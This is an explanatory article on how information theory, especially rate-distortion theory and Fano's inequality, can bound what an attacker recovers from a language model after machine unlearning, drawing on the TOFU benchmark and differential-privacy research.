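# What rate-distortion theory says about verifying that a model has forgotten something

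## What does it mean for a model to forget its training data?

Machine unlearning is a family of methods for removing the influence of chosen training data from a trained machine-learning model. Checking that the removal worked is hard because training spreads what it takes from each document across millions or billions of numerical weights, leaving no single entry to find and delete. Information theory, the mathematics of how much one quantity reveals about another, can define what a successful check must establish. One branch, rate-distortion theory, relates the number of bits a message carries about some data to how accurately anyone can rebuild the data from that message. If the message is a model and the data are the records it should have lost, the theory might provide a limit on what an attacker can recover.

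### Two hundred authors who do not exist

In *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 write biographies of 200 fictitious authors from preset attributes such as birthplace, birth year, genre and parents' occupations. Each author has 20 question-answer pairs, for a total of 4,000. The researchers fine-tuned existing language models on these pairs (continued their training on them), then set the task of making the models forget 2, 10 or 20 authors. Because the authors are invented, the models could only have learned about them from this data. The fictitious authors stand in for a private person who appears in a single Wikipedia article and wants a model to forget them. The benchmark is still in use. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) uses the ten-author version with a model from Meta's Llama 2 family.

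In that version, the *forget set*, F, is the 200 question-answer pairs about the ten authors. The *retain set*, R, is all the other training data, which includes the 3,800 pairs about the remaining 190 authors and the text the base model was first trained on. The *original model*, W, was trained on both sets. The *unlearned model*, W', is the result of applying an unlearning procedure to W. The *retrained model* is trained from scratch on R alone and is the usual standard of comparison. Making it takes little compute here because the base model never saw the ten authors, so only the fine-tuning has to be repeated without them. If F were a document from the base model's original training text, the base model would have to be retrained too.

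### Who wants forgetting, and of what

Privacy law gave researchers the first motive for making models forget data. Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right, with exceptions, to have companies erase their personal data. Machine-learning researchers often read the article as also covering models trained on that data, although Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) stress in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* that this reading is still debated. Copyright suits against OpenAI and Meta added a second motive. The third is safety, because developers would like to remove knowledge that helps with biological, chemical or computer attacks before they release a model to the public.

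An erasure request covers specific records, but a safety request covers an ability, and someone has to decide what that ability includes. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, ask whether a model that must "forget" bomb-making should lose only the step-by-step instructions or the relevant chemistry as well. The same problem arises with single facts. If a model must forget that Paris is the capital of France, someone has to decide whether it may still state that the Eiffel Tower stands in the French capital.

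A model can also still know a fact after the influence of a record containing it has been removed. If the same information appears elsewhere in R, as a duplicate, a paraphrase or an independent report, a retrained model will answer the question correctly from data it was allowed to train on. Generalization can have a similar effect. Bogen and colleagues point out that a developer could remove every copyrighted image of Spiderman from the training data and still get a model whose pictures resemble him.

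A model can also refuse to answer the questions in the forbidden set without having properly unlearned it. Yoon and colleagues imagine a developer who trains a model, without permission, on worked mathematical solutions generated by another company's model, and later has to make it unlearn them. If the solutions made the model better at mathematics in general, a model retrained without them would lack that improvement, so a properly unlearned model must lack it too.

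Yoon and colleagues propose reserving the word "unlearning" for the removal of a precisely specified F, judged against retraining, and using separate names for refusal, suppression and the editing of facts. This narrow definition has a clear advantage for verification because it provides a reference that does not depend on personal judgment. It will not satisfy someone worried about weapons, who would consider a retrained model a failure if it could still piece the recipe together from R.

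### Exact and approximate unlearning

Training starts from random weights and uses the examples in random order, so two retrainings on the same R end in different weights. Comparing the weights of two models therefore reveals little about whether one has forgotten its data, so the definition compares probability distributions instead. Unlearning is *exact* if W' has the same distribution over all possible models as the retrained model.

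Retraining from scratch meets this definition by construction, but it often takes too much compute to be practical for large models. Other exact methods reduce the compute by arranging the training in advance so that deletion affects less of it. *Machine Unlearning*, a survey by Xu, Wu and colleagues (2023), describes the best-known scheme, SISA, which splits the data into separate shards, trains an independent sub-model on each, and combines their predictions, for instance by majority vote. To delete a record, the operator retrains only the sub-model whose shard held it, starting from the last checkpoint saved before the record was used. SISA needs extra storage and often produces a weaker model, since no sub-model learns from the whole dataset.

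*Approximate* unlearning adjusts the finished weights without rerunning training. The simplest method is gradient ascent on F, which reverses ordinary training by changing the weights so that the answers in F become less likely. Influence functions are more delicate. They use the first and second derivatives of the training loss to estimate how the weights would have shifted if a record had counted for less, and the operator then applies that shift.

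How close is close enough? The general definition picks some measure of distance between the two distributions and a tolerance τ, and requires the distance to be at most τ. A popular choice comes from differential privacy, a framework for limiting what a computation reveals about any one person's record. For every set S of possible models it requires

Pr[W' in S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[retrained model in S] + δ,

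and the same with the two models swapped. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, no outcome can be more than about 10.5 per cent likelier under one procedure than under the other. Plenty of methods that go by the name of approximate unlearning come with no such inequality. Where proofs exist, Bogen and colleagues note, nearly all concern classifiers and similar models with a fixed menu of outputs, and they do not carry over directly to models that generate text.

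### Counting what one thing reveals about another

One measure of forgetting is the distance between W' and a retrained model. The other is the number of bits that W' still reveals about F. Both use a few standard quantities, which Polyanskiy and Wu (2023) explain in full in *Information Theory*.

*Entropy* is the average uncertainty about a random quantity X before anyone observes it:

H(X) = Σ p(x) log (1/p(x)).

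With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit. With natural logarithms it is the nat, which equals 1.44 bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has 0.47 bits. *Conditional entropy*, H(X|Y), is the average uncertainty about X that remains once Y is known. *Mutual information* is the difference, the average number of bits that Y reveals about X:

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y).

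Suppose a fair coin flip decides whether an invented author was born north or south of the equator, and a model asked about it answers wrongly with probability δ (unrelated to the δ of the previous definition). The answer leaves h(δ) bits of uncertainty, the entropy of a coin with bias δ, so it reveals 1 − h(δ) bits. At an error rate of 10 per cent that is 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits, and at 50 per cent it is zero. At 100 per cent it is a full bit, because anyone who knows that the model is always wrong can reverse its answer. Driving a model's accuracy on the forget set down to zero can therefore preserve the information, so the right target is the error rate of someone who never had F.

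The calculation needs F to be random, which in practice means fixing what an attacker could have believed beforehand. A biography the attacker already holds has no bits left to reveal. Much of what an attacker may hold is in R, and *conditional mutual information* takes account of it:

I(W';F|R) = H(F|R) − H(F|W',R).

For an attacker who knows the retain set R, the *surviving information* is what the unlearned model reveals about F beyond what R already reveals. It is exactly zero for the retrained model, provided nobody used F to choose the training settings, because that model depends only on R and on random numbers independent of F.

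Conditioning on R can lower or raise the count. If R contains a copy of a forgotten fact, the surviving information about that fact is zero even though W' can reproduce it. Polyanskiy and Wu illustrate an increase with two independent fair coin flips, X and Z, and a variable Y that records only whether they differ. Someone who sees only Y learns nothing about X, but someone who also sees Z can work out X exactly. In the same way, weights that look uninformative to an outsider could reveal F to someone who has R.

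Two further quantities compare probability distributions directly. The *Kullback–Leibler divergence* from P to Q is

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log (P(x)/Q(x)).

The divergence D(P‖Q) is zero only when P and Q are equal, and it is not symmetric. If P is a fair coin and Q is a coin that always lands heads, D(P‖Q) is infinite, because a single tail from P rules out Q. D(Q‖P) is only 1 bit, because each head from Q is modest evidence against P. Mutual information is the divergence between the joint distribution of X and Y and the distribution they would have if they were independent.

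*Total variation* is half the sum of the absolute differences,

TV(P,Q) = ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|,

and it equals the largest gap between the probabilities that P and Q give to any one event. For the two coins it is ½. It also has a practical meaning. Someone who sees one draw, and knows that the two sources are equally likely, can name the right source with probability at most (1 + TV)/2, here 75 per cent. Pinsker's inequality ties the two measures together: TV is at most the square root of D/2, with D in nats. If the divergence between the unlearned and the retrained model is 0.02 nats, total variation is at most 0.1, and no test on a single model, however clever, tells them apart more than 55 per cent of the time.

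### Processing cannot add information

One theorem does most of the work in any argument about what an attacker can extract. Let A be anything that someone computes from W', perhaps with the help of random numbers unrelated to F: a set of answers, a compressed copy, a guess at the deleted biographies. The *data-processing inequality* states that A reveals no more about F than W' does. The proof splits the information in W' and A together in two different ways:

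I(F; W',A) = I(F;W') + I(F;A|W') = I(F;W'), because once W' is known, A has nothing further to do with F;

I(F; W',A) = I(F;A) + I(F;W'|A) ≥ I(F;A), because mutual information is never negative.

Hence I(F;A) ≤ I(F;W'). The same argument holds conditional on R, so an attacker who also has the retain set can learn at most I(W';F|R) about F from the weights.

The condition on A matters because the attacker could bring in outside information about F. If the attacker trains W' further on documents that mention the ten authors, the model's later output may be partly based on those documents.

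Unlearning can also break the condition. Most procedures take F as an input to specify what to remove. W' is then a function of both W and F, so the theorem does not guarantee that W' holds less information about F than W did. For example, after a model is trained to refuse questions about ten named people, the list of names may be easier to extract from it than before.

### Outputs, activations and weights

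An outsider can have three levels of access to a model. A customer using it over the internet sees its *outputs*, the text it returns for each prompt. Someone running the model on their own machine can also record its *activations*, the intermediate numbers the network computes between prompt and answer. Anyone who has downloaded the model has its *weights*, which produce the activations and outputs, and can inspect, compress or further train them.

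For any fixed set of prompts, the model computes its activations from its weights and its outputs from its activations, as long as we count the final scores from which it draws each word as activations. By the data-processing inequality, the outputs therefore reveal at most as much about F as the activations do, and the activations at most as much as the weights. A proven upper limit on the information about F in the weights also applies to the activations and outputs, but a low measurement at the outputs puts no limit on the information in the activations or weights.

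Yet most tests examine a model's outputs. According to Yoon and colleagues, benchmarks most often judge forgetting successful when the model no longer reproduces the reference answer. But they also cite cases in which brief further training, or just storing the weights at lower numerical precision, brought "forgotten" material back.

A model can forget at the level of its replies without forgetting anything at the level of its weights. Suppose we leave W unchanged and add a filter that blocks every reply about the ten authors. A customer who asks about them learns none of their 200 answers, but the weights contain as much information about F as before. Training the model to reply "I don't know" does change the weights, but the replies look the same whether the weights have lost the answers or still contain them. Maini and colleagues raised this problem when they introduced the invented authors,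 asking how anyone could tell whether a model that always abstains when asked about a person still contains extractable information about them.

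## How well can deleted data be rebuilt from a given number of bits?

Suppose a developer has proved that an unlearned model holds at most 100 bits about its forget set, which included someone's biography. Rate-distortion theory, which Claude Shannon created to study lossy compression, can convert that bound into a limit on how accurately an attacker could rebuild the biography. In lossy compression, an engineer stores a recording in fewer bits than an exact copy needs and accepts some error on playback. Here the forget set F corresponds to the recording, the unlearned model W' to the compressed file, and the attacker's reconstruction to the playback.

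### Bits against errors

The calculation starts with a *distortion measure*, a rule d(x, x̂) that assigns a number to the error when someone reconstructs x as x̂. For a yes/no fact, the usual rule gives 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one, so the average distortion D is the error rate. For a quantity such as a person's weight, the usual measure is the squared error.

The *rate-distortion function* is the least information that a reconstruction X̂ must contain about the source X if its average distortion is to be at most D:

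R(D) = min I(X;X̂), over every way of producing X̂ from X with average distortion at most D.

The D in brackets distinguishes R(D) from the retain set R. In *Rate Distortion Theory*, Cover and Thomas (1991) prove that the minimum R(D) is also the fewest bits per symbol that any compression scheme can use to reach distortion D on long sequences.

For fair yes/no facts, R(D) = 1 − h(D) bits per fact for error rates D up to one half, where h is again the entropy of a biased coin. Each fact starts with one bit of uncertainty. Given the reconstruction, the only remaining uncertainty is whether it is wrong, which is at most h(D) bits, so the reconstruction must contain at least 1 − h(D) bits about the fact. An answer that is wrong at random with probability D contains exactly this minimum.

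The formula for a question with q equally likely answers has one more term, because an attacker who learns that an answer is wrong still has q − 1 others to choose from. For a Gaussian (bell-curve) quantity with variance σ², each extra bit cuts the mean squared error to a quarter. The last column of the table gives the lowest average error achievable with a tenth of a bit per fact.

| Kind of fact | R(D), in bits | Error of a blind guess | Lowest error at 0.1 bit per fact |
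|---|---|---|---|
| Fair yes/no fact | 1 − h(D) | 50% | 31.6% |
| Question with q equally likely answers | log q − h(D) − D log(q − 1) | 75% for q = 4 | 57.9% for q = 4 |
| Gaussian quantity, squared error | ½ log(σ²/D) | σ² | 0.87σ² |

### A floor under every attack

The *converse* is the half of the theory that matters for unlearning. It proves that no method can do better than the curve. Suppose that n facts F₁, …, Fₙ are independent of one another and of the retain set R, and that the surviving information I(W';F|R) is at most B bits. An attacker who has W' and R produces a reconstruction F̂ by any method. Let Dᵢ be the average distortion on fact i, and let D be the average of the Dᵢ.

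1. I(F;F̂) ≤ B. By the data-processing inequality, F̂ reveals no more about F than W' and R do together, and R alone reveals nothing about these facts.
2. I(F;F̂) ≥ Σ I(Fᵢ;F̂ᵢ). Because the facts are independent, their initial uncertainties simply add up. Afterwards, someone who uses all of F̂ is no more uncertain about fact i than someone who looks only at F̂ᵢ.
3. I(Fᵢ;F̂ᵢ) ≥ R(Dᵢ), because R(Dᵢ) is by definition the smallest mutual information compatible with distortion Dᵢ.
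4. Σ R(Dᵢ) ≥ n·R(D), because the curve is convex (it sags between any two of its points), so the average of several heights on it is at least the height at the average distortion.

Together, the steps give n·R(D) ≤ B. Since R(D) falls as D grows, the average distortion D cannot be lower than the value at which n·R(D), the rate for the whole forget set, equals B.

Cover and Thomas start their version from the size of the compressed file. That would be useless here, because a model with seven billion 16-bit weights can hold 112 billion bits, far more than most forget sets contain. If we start from mutual information instead, only the bits about F count.

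None of the four steps depends on how the attacker works. The first step covers every computation on W', including techniques not yet invented, whatever the attacker's computing power. Attackers who lack R can do no better than those who have it, since anyone who has R can ignore it.

The floor changes if the attacker has other material, T, about F. The quantity to limit is then I(W';F|R,T), and the curve has to describe the uncertainty that remains after reading T. Suppose T contains 500 out of 1,000 yes/no facts and the weights provide 100 bits about the other 500, or 0.2 bits per unknown fact. The attacker then errs on at least 24.3% of the unknown facts, or about 12% of the whole thousand. With T alone, the error would have been 25% of the thousand.

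An attacker who fine-tunes W' on documents about the ten forgotten authors adds a T of this kind. Like knowledge of R, T can lower or raise the number of surviving bits, so the analysis has to include it.

Researchers disagree about how much data to assume an attacker has. The standard definition of unlearning protects against someone who has the entire retain set. Lu, Sekhari and Sridharan (2025), in *System-Aware Unlearning Algorithms*, call this assumption unrealistic and consider an attacker who can get only what the system still stores after deletion. They also point out that matching a retrained model is a sensible privacy goal only if the retain set reveals little about the deleted records.

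### A thousand yes/no facts

Suppose F consists of one yes/no fact about each of 1,000 people. Each fact is decided by a fair coin flip, and R contains no information about any of them. If at most 100 bits survive, there is at most 0.1 bit per fact. Setting 1 − h(D) = 0.1 gives D = 0.316, so no attacker can bring the average error below about 31.6%. An attacker can therefore get at most about 684 facts right on average, compared with 500 by guessing.

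A smaller case with three facts and one bit shows how 100 bits can give an attacker 184 extra right answers. If the bit records the first fact, the attacker gets that one right and guesses the other two, for an average error of 33%. If the bit instead records the majority answer among the three, and the attacker gives that answer for all of them, the average error drops to 25%. Encoding more facts together lowers the error further, down to a limit of 17.4% at one bit for every three facts. For the thousand facts, the 100 bits could identify one sheet on a list of 2¹⁰⁰ random answer sheets that the attacker already has. On a list that long, the sheet closest to the truth has roughly 316 mistakes.

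Ordinary training has no reason to store facts this efficiently, so a real attacker will probably do worse than the floor permits.

Reconstruction is guaranteed to be little better than guessing only if almost no information survives. Guaranteeing an average error of at least 45% requires that at most 7.2 bits survive for all thousand people combined. For an error of at least 49%, the limit is 0.29 bits.

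### What an average hides

A model that keeps 100 of the facts perfectly and nothing about the other 900 holds 100 bits. The attacker gets the 100 right and guesses the rest, so the average error is 450 in 1,000, or 45%. This is well above the floor of 31.6%, but the 100 people whose facts it kept have no protection.

Cover and Thomas note that their theory does not apply directly if distortion means the worst error on any one symbol instead of the average. But it does apply to one person at a time. Require that, for every person i,

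I(Fᵢ;W' | R, all the other facts) ≤ b.

With b = 0.1 bit, the attacker's error rate is at least 31.6% for each person. The model that keeps 100 facts fails this test because it holds a full bit about each of 100 people. The condition on "all the other facts" covers cases like the two coin flips, where anyone who knows one answer and whether the two agree can work out the other.

Privacy researchers arrived at the same fix. *Differential Privacy as a Mutual Information Constraint* (Cuff and Yu, 2016) takes the largest such per-record quantity over all records and all distributions the data might have. It proves that limiting this largest value is equivalent to (ε,δ)-differential privacy, in the sense that a strong enough guarantee of either kind implies a guarantee of the other. *Information-Theoretic Approaches to Differential Privacy* (Ünsal and Önen, 2022) describes the attacker behind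 this definition as someone who knows every entry in the dataset except one and wants to learn that one.

A limit on the information that survives about each person still averages over runs of the unlearning procedure. Suppose a procedure works perfectly in nine runs out of ten and does nothing in the other. On average, 100 of the 1,000 bits survive, which is 0.1 bit per person even when the attacker knows everyone else's answers. The attacker's average error for each person is 45%, but in one run out of ten the attacker recovers all 1,000 facts.

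This procedure cannot satisfy differential privacy with δ = 0, because changing one person's answer from yes to no reduces the chance of some outcomes from 10% to zero, which no finite ε permits. It can satisfy (ε,δ)-differential privacy only if δ is at least 0.1. *An information theorist's tour of differential privacy* (2025) expresses the guarantee in terms of an attacker choosing between two candidate answers. The attacker's false-alarm rate plus e^ε times the miss rate must be at least 1 − δ, and the same must hold with the two rates swapped. With ε = 1 and δ = 0, an attacker who initially considers both answers equally likely will be wrong about any given person at least 26.9% of the time.

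Another fix is to limit the whole distribution of the distortion instead of its mean. Kalantari, Kosut and Sankar (2017), in *Information-Theoretic Privacy with General Distortion Constraints*, study both kinds of limit for published data. One caps the average of a cost that depends on the distortion, and the other caps the probability that the distortion exceeds each possible level. Both limit how much the published data are damaged. Someone protecting a forget set needs to limit the opposite tail, the probability that an attacker's reconstruction is too accurate.

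### Guessing a secret exactly

Sometimes only an exact guess does any harm, as with a password. Let X be a secret with M possible values, and let e be the probability that the attacker's guess is wrong. We can describe what remains uncertain after the guess in two stages. Whether the guess is wrong accounts for at most h(e) bits. If it is wrong, which happens a fraction e of the time, the true value is one of M − 1 others, and that accounts for at most log(M − 1) bits. Hence

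H(X|W') ≤ h(e) + e·log(M − 1).

This is *Fano's inequality*. If the secret is equally likely to be any of M choices, it is the rate-distortion bound with the probability of a wrong guess as the distortion. When M = 2, the last term vanishes and the inequality becomes H(X|W') ≤ h(e). For a fair yes/no fact with at most B bits surviving, this implies 1 − B ≤ h(e), which is the formula that gives the 31.6% figure.

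The inequality also applies to the thousand facts treated as one secret with 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible values. If 100 bits survive, the chance of guessing the entire list is at most just over 10%. The procedure that fails completely one time in ten nearly reaches this limit.

Guo, Sablayrolles and Sanjabi (2022), in *Analyzing Privacy Leakage in Machine Learning via Multiple Hypothesis Testing*, apply Fano's inequality to models trained with differential privacy. Their attacker has the trained model, the rest of the training data and possibly part of the target record, and tries to guess an unknown attribute with M possible values. They convert the privacy parameter ε into a limit on mutual information, then solve Fano's inequality numerically for the lowest possible error. They report the result as an *advantage*, the improvement over the best blind guess, scaled so that guessing correctly every time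 scores 1.

The same amount of leakage is much less dangerous for a secret with many possible values. A random ten-digit number has an entropy of about 23 nats. If half of that (11.5 nats) leaks, the bound still limits the chance of an exact guess to about 53%. A yes/no fact has only 0.69 nats of entropy in total. Guo and colleagues conclude that a tolerable ε grows with log M, where M is the number of possible values.

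The researchers tested the bound on a model that predicts patients' doses of warfarin, a blood thinner. The attacker wanted to know which of three variants of a gene a patient had, the most common of which occurred in 36.7% of patients. With moderate random noise added to the model's parameters, the bound limited the attacker's advantage to about 0.1, which means a success rate of at most 43%. All three attacks they tried stayed below the bound.

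In another test, Guo and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on a single sentence that gave "John Smith's credit card number" as a token chosen at random from 50,256. At ε = 6, the bound limited the advantage to about 0.5, and the actual attack achieved much less. They suspect that most of the gap came from converting ε into mutual information. In a simulation where they could compute the mutual information exactly, the bound matched the best attack.

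### Reconstruction in privacy research

Privacy researchers had already been using rate-distortion theory for years, but mostly with another meaning of distortion. *Information-Theoretic Foundations of Differential Privacy* (Mir, 2013) connected differentially private procedures to the rate-distortion framework. *On the Relation Between Identifiability, Differential Privacy and Mutual-Information Privacy* (2014) made the correspondence explicit. In its setup, a publisher wants to release a dataset with at most a given distortion while revealing as little as possible about the original. The smallest achievable leakage is the rate-distortion function.

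There D measures the damage to what the publisher releases, so a lower D is better for legitimate users. In the converse above, D is the attacker's error, and the people whose data is in the forget set want it high. Both use the same curve, but a result for one can't replace a result for the other. *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (Xu and Strohmer, 2025) applies the publisher's version to unlearning by trading off what a model reveals against its usefulness.

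*Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries* (Balle, Cherubin and Hayes, 2022) defines robustness directly in terms of the attacker's error. The attacker has the finished weights, the training algorithm and every training record except one. A training procedure is *(η,γ)-reconstruction robust* if no such attacker can rebuild the missing record to within an error of η with probability greater than γ. Here η corresponds to the distortion, but γ limits how often the attacker gets within that error rather than the average error.

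Let κ be the success rate of the best guess made without looking at the model. Balle and colleagues prove that under ε-differential privacy, an attacker's success rate is at most κ·e^ε. For a random ten-digit number, κ is one in ten billion, so even ε = 10, which privacy researchers normally consider very weak, limits the attacker's chance to about two in a million. If we knew only that the mutual information was at most 10 nats, Fano's inequality would allow a success rate of up to 46%. The limits differ because a procedure can satisfy the second condition without satisfying the first. For example, a procedure that reveals the entire number 40% of the time and nothing otherwise has a mutual information of about 9.2 nats, but it does not satisfy differential privacy with ε = 10.

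Balle and colleagues also show that training data can be rebuilt from ordinary models. They trained a second neural network to take a classifier's weights as input and output the missing training image. It rebuilt handwritten digits and small photographs in recognizable detail from classifiers with up to 100,000 weights. When the developer trained the classifier with differential privacy, the attack failed even at values of ε too large to hide whether a given record had been in the training data.

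γ is a probability over both the missing record and the randomness of training, so their definition does not guarantee protection in every run either. A stricter version requires the limit to hold for every model that training could produce. Pure ε-differential privacy guarantees this, but the relaxed forms that developers commonly use to train neural networks do not.

### Measuring error in text

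All of these bounds depend on how error is defined, and the obvious definitions work badly for text. Suppose a forgotten biography states that an author "was born in Kuwait City in 1956", and an attacker recovers "the novelist, a native of Kuwait's capital, turned 44 in the year 2000". Compared word by word, the second phrase is almost entirely wrong, although it reveals both facts. Counting wrong characters also works badly, because a sentence missing all its vowels is usually still readable, whereas one wrong digit makes a card number useless to a thief.

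The problem is older than language models. Cover and Thomas note that shifting a speech recording slightly in time produces a large squared error, even though a listener would hear no difference. Balle and colleagues give the example of an attacker who reconstructs a photograph of a car, getting the licence plate right but the background wrong. They regard the choice of error measure and of the threshold for a successful attack as a policy question that depends on what would harm the person involved.

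Exact matching also misses partial leaks. Guo and colleagues count an attribute as leaked only if the attacker guesses it exactly, so guessing 50 for someone aged 49 counts as a failure, just like guessing 20. They suggest grouping ages into ranges. An attacker who learns the first five digits of the ten-digit number for certain has gained 11.5 nats but has only a 1 in 100,000 chance of guessing the full number.

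One workable approach is to score the facts in a text instead of its wording. *TOFU* suits this approach because it generated each invented author's biography from a list of attributes. An evaluator can score the birthplace as a multiple-choice question, the birth year by its distance from the truth, and the genre as right or wrong. A paraphrase that preserves these facts then has zero distortion. However, this approach doesn't measure anything missing from the list.

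Another approach avoids a numerical distance altogether. Xiao and Devadas (2022), in *PAC Privacy*, allow any yes/no test of success, such as "a reader of the reconstruction could answer the question about the author's parents". To see how bits limit success, compare the real situation with one in which the attacker gets a model unrelated to this forget set. Let s be the success rate in the real situation and s₀ the success rate of the best blind guess. The mutual information is the divergence between the two situations, and reducing each to "success" or "failure" cannot increase it. So, for any s above s₀,

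s·log(s/s₀) + (1 − s)·log((1 − s)/(1 − s₀)) ≤ B.

If a blind guess passes the test 1% of the time and one bit survives, no attacker can pass it more than about 28% of the time. For a uniformly random secret and a test that demands an exact match, s₀ is 1/M and the inequality reduces to Fano's.

The limit B does not depend on the distortion measure, so a developer who has proved it once can apply it to any measure that a court or complainant proposes later. For each new measure, the developer has to recalculate only the conversion from bits to errors and the success rate of a blind guess. That success rate matters a great deal. *ATTAXONOMY* (2024), a study of what differential privacy guarantees against practical attackers, stresses that η and γ may mean little on their own because they depend so heavily on the data and the error measure.

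A limit on the whole text can also be too loose to protect the facts that matter. Suppose each of the ten forgotten authors was equally likely to come from any of 200 countries and to have been born in any year of a century. Country and birth year then amount to 14.3 bits per author, or 143 bits for all ten. The exact wording of their 200 answers contains many more bits than that. A proof that at most 200 bits survive would therefore rule out a word-for-word copy of the answers, but not a record of every author's country and birth year.

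## Which information counts as surviving?

The number of surviving bits limits how well anyone can rebuild the forget set F, so a developer who promises such a limit has to specify which bits count. The simplest candidate is I(W';F), all the information that the unlearned model W' contains about F. This measure fails when F and the retain set R contain the same fact. A model retrained on R alone is the standard for successful forgetting, but it can learn the shared fact from R, so its I(W';F) is above zero.

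Real training data is full of such overlaps. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, trained language models from scratch and collected the 50-token passages that each model could complete word for word from the first half (a token is a word or part of one). They deleted those passages from the data and trained again, but the retrained models still completed up to 40% of them. When the researchers also removed any text that shared five consecutive tokens with a passage, the models still completed about 1%. Every passage they looked up had near-duplicates in the training data. Under the strictest filter, more of the remaining passages were patterns easy to continue, such as counting in Roman numerals.

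### Four hard cases

One way to correct for what R implies about F is to subtract the information that the retrained model, V, gives about F. The result is the *excess*, I(W';F) − I(V;F). The alternative is to condition on R, which gives the surviving information, I(W';F|R). The table compares the measures, in bits, when F is a single yes/no fact with both answers equally likely.

| Case | Plain I(W';F) | Excess over V | Surviving information |
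|---|---|---|---|
| R repeats the fact often, and both W' and V give it correctly | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| R mentions the fact once, too rarely for V to learn it, but W' gives it correctly | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| W' records only whether the fact matches an unrelated coin flip in R | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| R repeats the fact often, but unlearning has wiped W' completely | 0 | −1 | 0 |

If R mentions the fact only once, the surviving information is zero, but a customer who has only the model learns something they could not have learned from a retrained model. In the coin-flip example, the excess is zero, although anyone who has R can recover the fact.

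A direct comparison with retraining catches both problems. Averaged over the possible F and R,

D(W' given F and R ‖ V given R) = I(W';F|R) + D(W' given R ‖ V given R).

The left side is the divergence between the unlearned and the retrained model. The right side splits this divergence into the surviving information and a remainder, which measures how W' differs from V in ways that R alone accounts for. The fact mentioned once in R contributes to the remainder, but so does any harmless difference, such as one caused by a slightly longer training run. If a procedure satisfies the differential-privacy inequality with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0 for every F and R, the left side is at most 0.1 nats, so at most 0.14 bits of information about the whole forget set survive.

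Protecting against attackers who have the training data requires I(W';F|R) to be small, while protecting against ordinary customers also requires the remainder to be small.

Spartalis, Semertzidis and colleagues (2025), in *LoTUS*, instead separate two kinds of information that an image classifier's output reveals about an image. Global information includes the general shape of a cat, while subset-specific information includes the fur pattern of one cat in F. They want unlearning to remove only the subset-specific part. Since either part is hard to measure, they substitute an accuracy target, under which the unlearned model should be as accurate on F as the original model was on images it had never seen. This target assumes that R still contains other pictures of the same classes, and that the unseen images resemble those in F. It also concerns the model's output when given an image, so it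 doesn't limit what an attacker without the image could read from the weights.

### A fixed dataset has no entropy

All the measures in the table treat F as random, but a real forget set is one fixed collection of documents. If we treat F as a constant, H(F) = 0, so I(W';F) is zero for every model, including one that recites F in full. To get a nonzero value, we need a probability distribution over the forget sets that might have existed, and the documents don't determine one. In *Where is the Information in a Deep Neural Network?*, Achille, Paolini and Soatto (2019) point out that nobody can compute the Shannon information in a network's weights from a single dataset.

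The choice of distribution changes the result, even when the weights are the same. If W' correctly gives an author's country, it provides 7.6 bits to someone who thought 200 countries equally likely, but only 4.3 bits to someone who had already narrowed the list to 20.

One response is to state the distribution explicitly. *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* (2026) measures what a model reveals about a dataset drawn from a stated "analysis distribution". In *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?* (2020), the observer knows the distribution the data came from but not the particular sample. A limit on information measured this way holds only for attackers whose beliefs match the stated distribution. Differential privacy avoids this problem because its inequality must hold for every possible dataset.

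Even with an agreed distribution, someone has to decide what counts as a leak. In *Data Reconstruction*, Cohen, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) imagine a training set in which about half the pictures are the Mona Lisa and the rest are photographs of ordinary citizens. The attacker succeeds by reproducing any one of them. A blind guess of "the Mona Lisa" almost always works, so an attack that extracts a citizen's photograph cannot beat the best blind guess, and a definition based on that comparison would miss the leak. They propose checking each reconstruction against both the real dataset and a fresh one from the same distribution. This distinguishes the citizen's photograph, which matches only the real dataset, from the Mona Lisa, which matches both.

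Another reply is to draw secrets at random and plant them in the data before training. The entropy of these secrets depends on how the developer generated them, whatever anyone believes. The random card token that Guo and colleagues used is an example. But the measurement applies only to the planted secrets, and it may not carry over to a real biography, which may appear more often in the data or fit better with what the model has already learned. The method also can't be used on a model that was trained without planted secrets.

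### Measuring memory by description length

A third reply applies to a single text and a single model, so it needs no distribution over datasets. The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a text is the length of the shortest computer program that prints it. A thousand repetitions of "34" have low complexity because a one-line program prints them, whereas a thousand random digits usually need a program that contains nearly all of their information. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) define what a model has memorized about a text as how much shorter the shortest program becomes when it can consult the model. They prove that, on average over random datasets, their measure stays within a constant of the one based on mutual information.

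No algorithm can compute Kolmogorov complexity exactly, so Morris and colleagues estimate it using language models. With arithmetic coding, a standard compression method, a model that assigns a text probability p can compress it to about log(1/p) bits. They count as memorized only the bits that the trained model saves beyond a reference model, which represents general knowledge. In their example, a model that can do arithmetic may answer a training question asking for the value of 2¹⁰⁰ without having memorized the answer. If the reference model compresses a text to 60 bits and the trained model compresses it to 20, the trained model has memorized 40 bits. If the reference model compresses it to 15, the count is zero. For unlearning, the natural reference is the retrained model, and the count is then a single-text version of the excess.

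The researchers measured how much a model can hold by training small GPT-2-style models on random sequences, which offer nothing to generalize from. Each sequence had 64 tokens, drawn uniformly from 2,048 possibilities, and so contained 704 bits. The models memorized more and more until they reached about 3.6 bits per parameter. One with 6.86 million parameters levelled off at about 25 million bits, equivalent to about 36,000 complete sequences. Training with 32-bit instead of 16-bit numbers raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

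These figures are not upper limits on what a model can store. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports 0.78 bits per parameter for another family of models in a similar experiment with random labels, and describes its maxima as amounts the models stored rather than limits.

The estimate can be far too low for an unlearned model because it relies on the model's outputs, the probabilities it assigns to text. A model trained to reply "I don't know" gives the true answer a tiny probability, so the estimate drops to zero whatever the weights contain. For ordinary text, the estimate can also be too high, because a poor reference model makes the text look harder to compress than it is.

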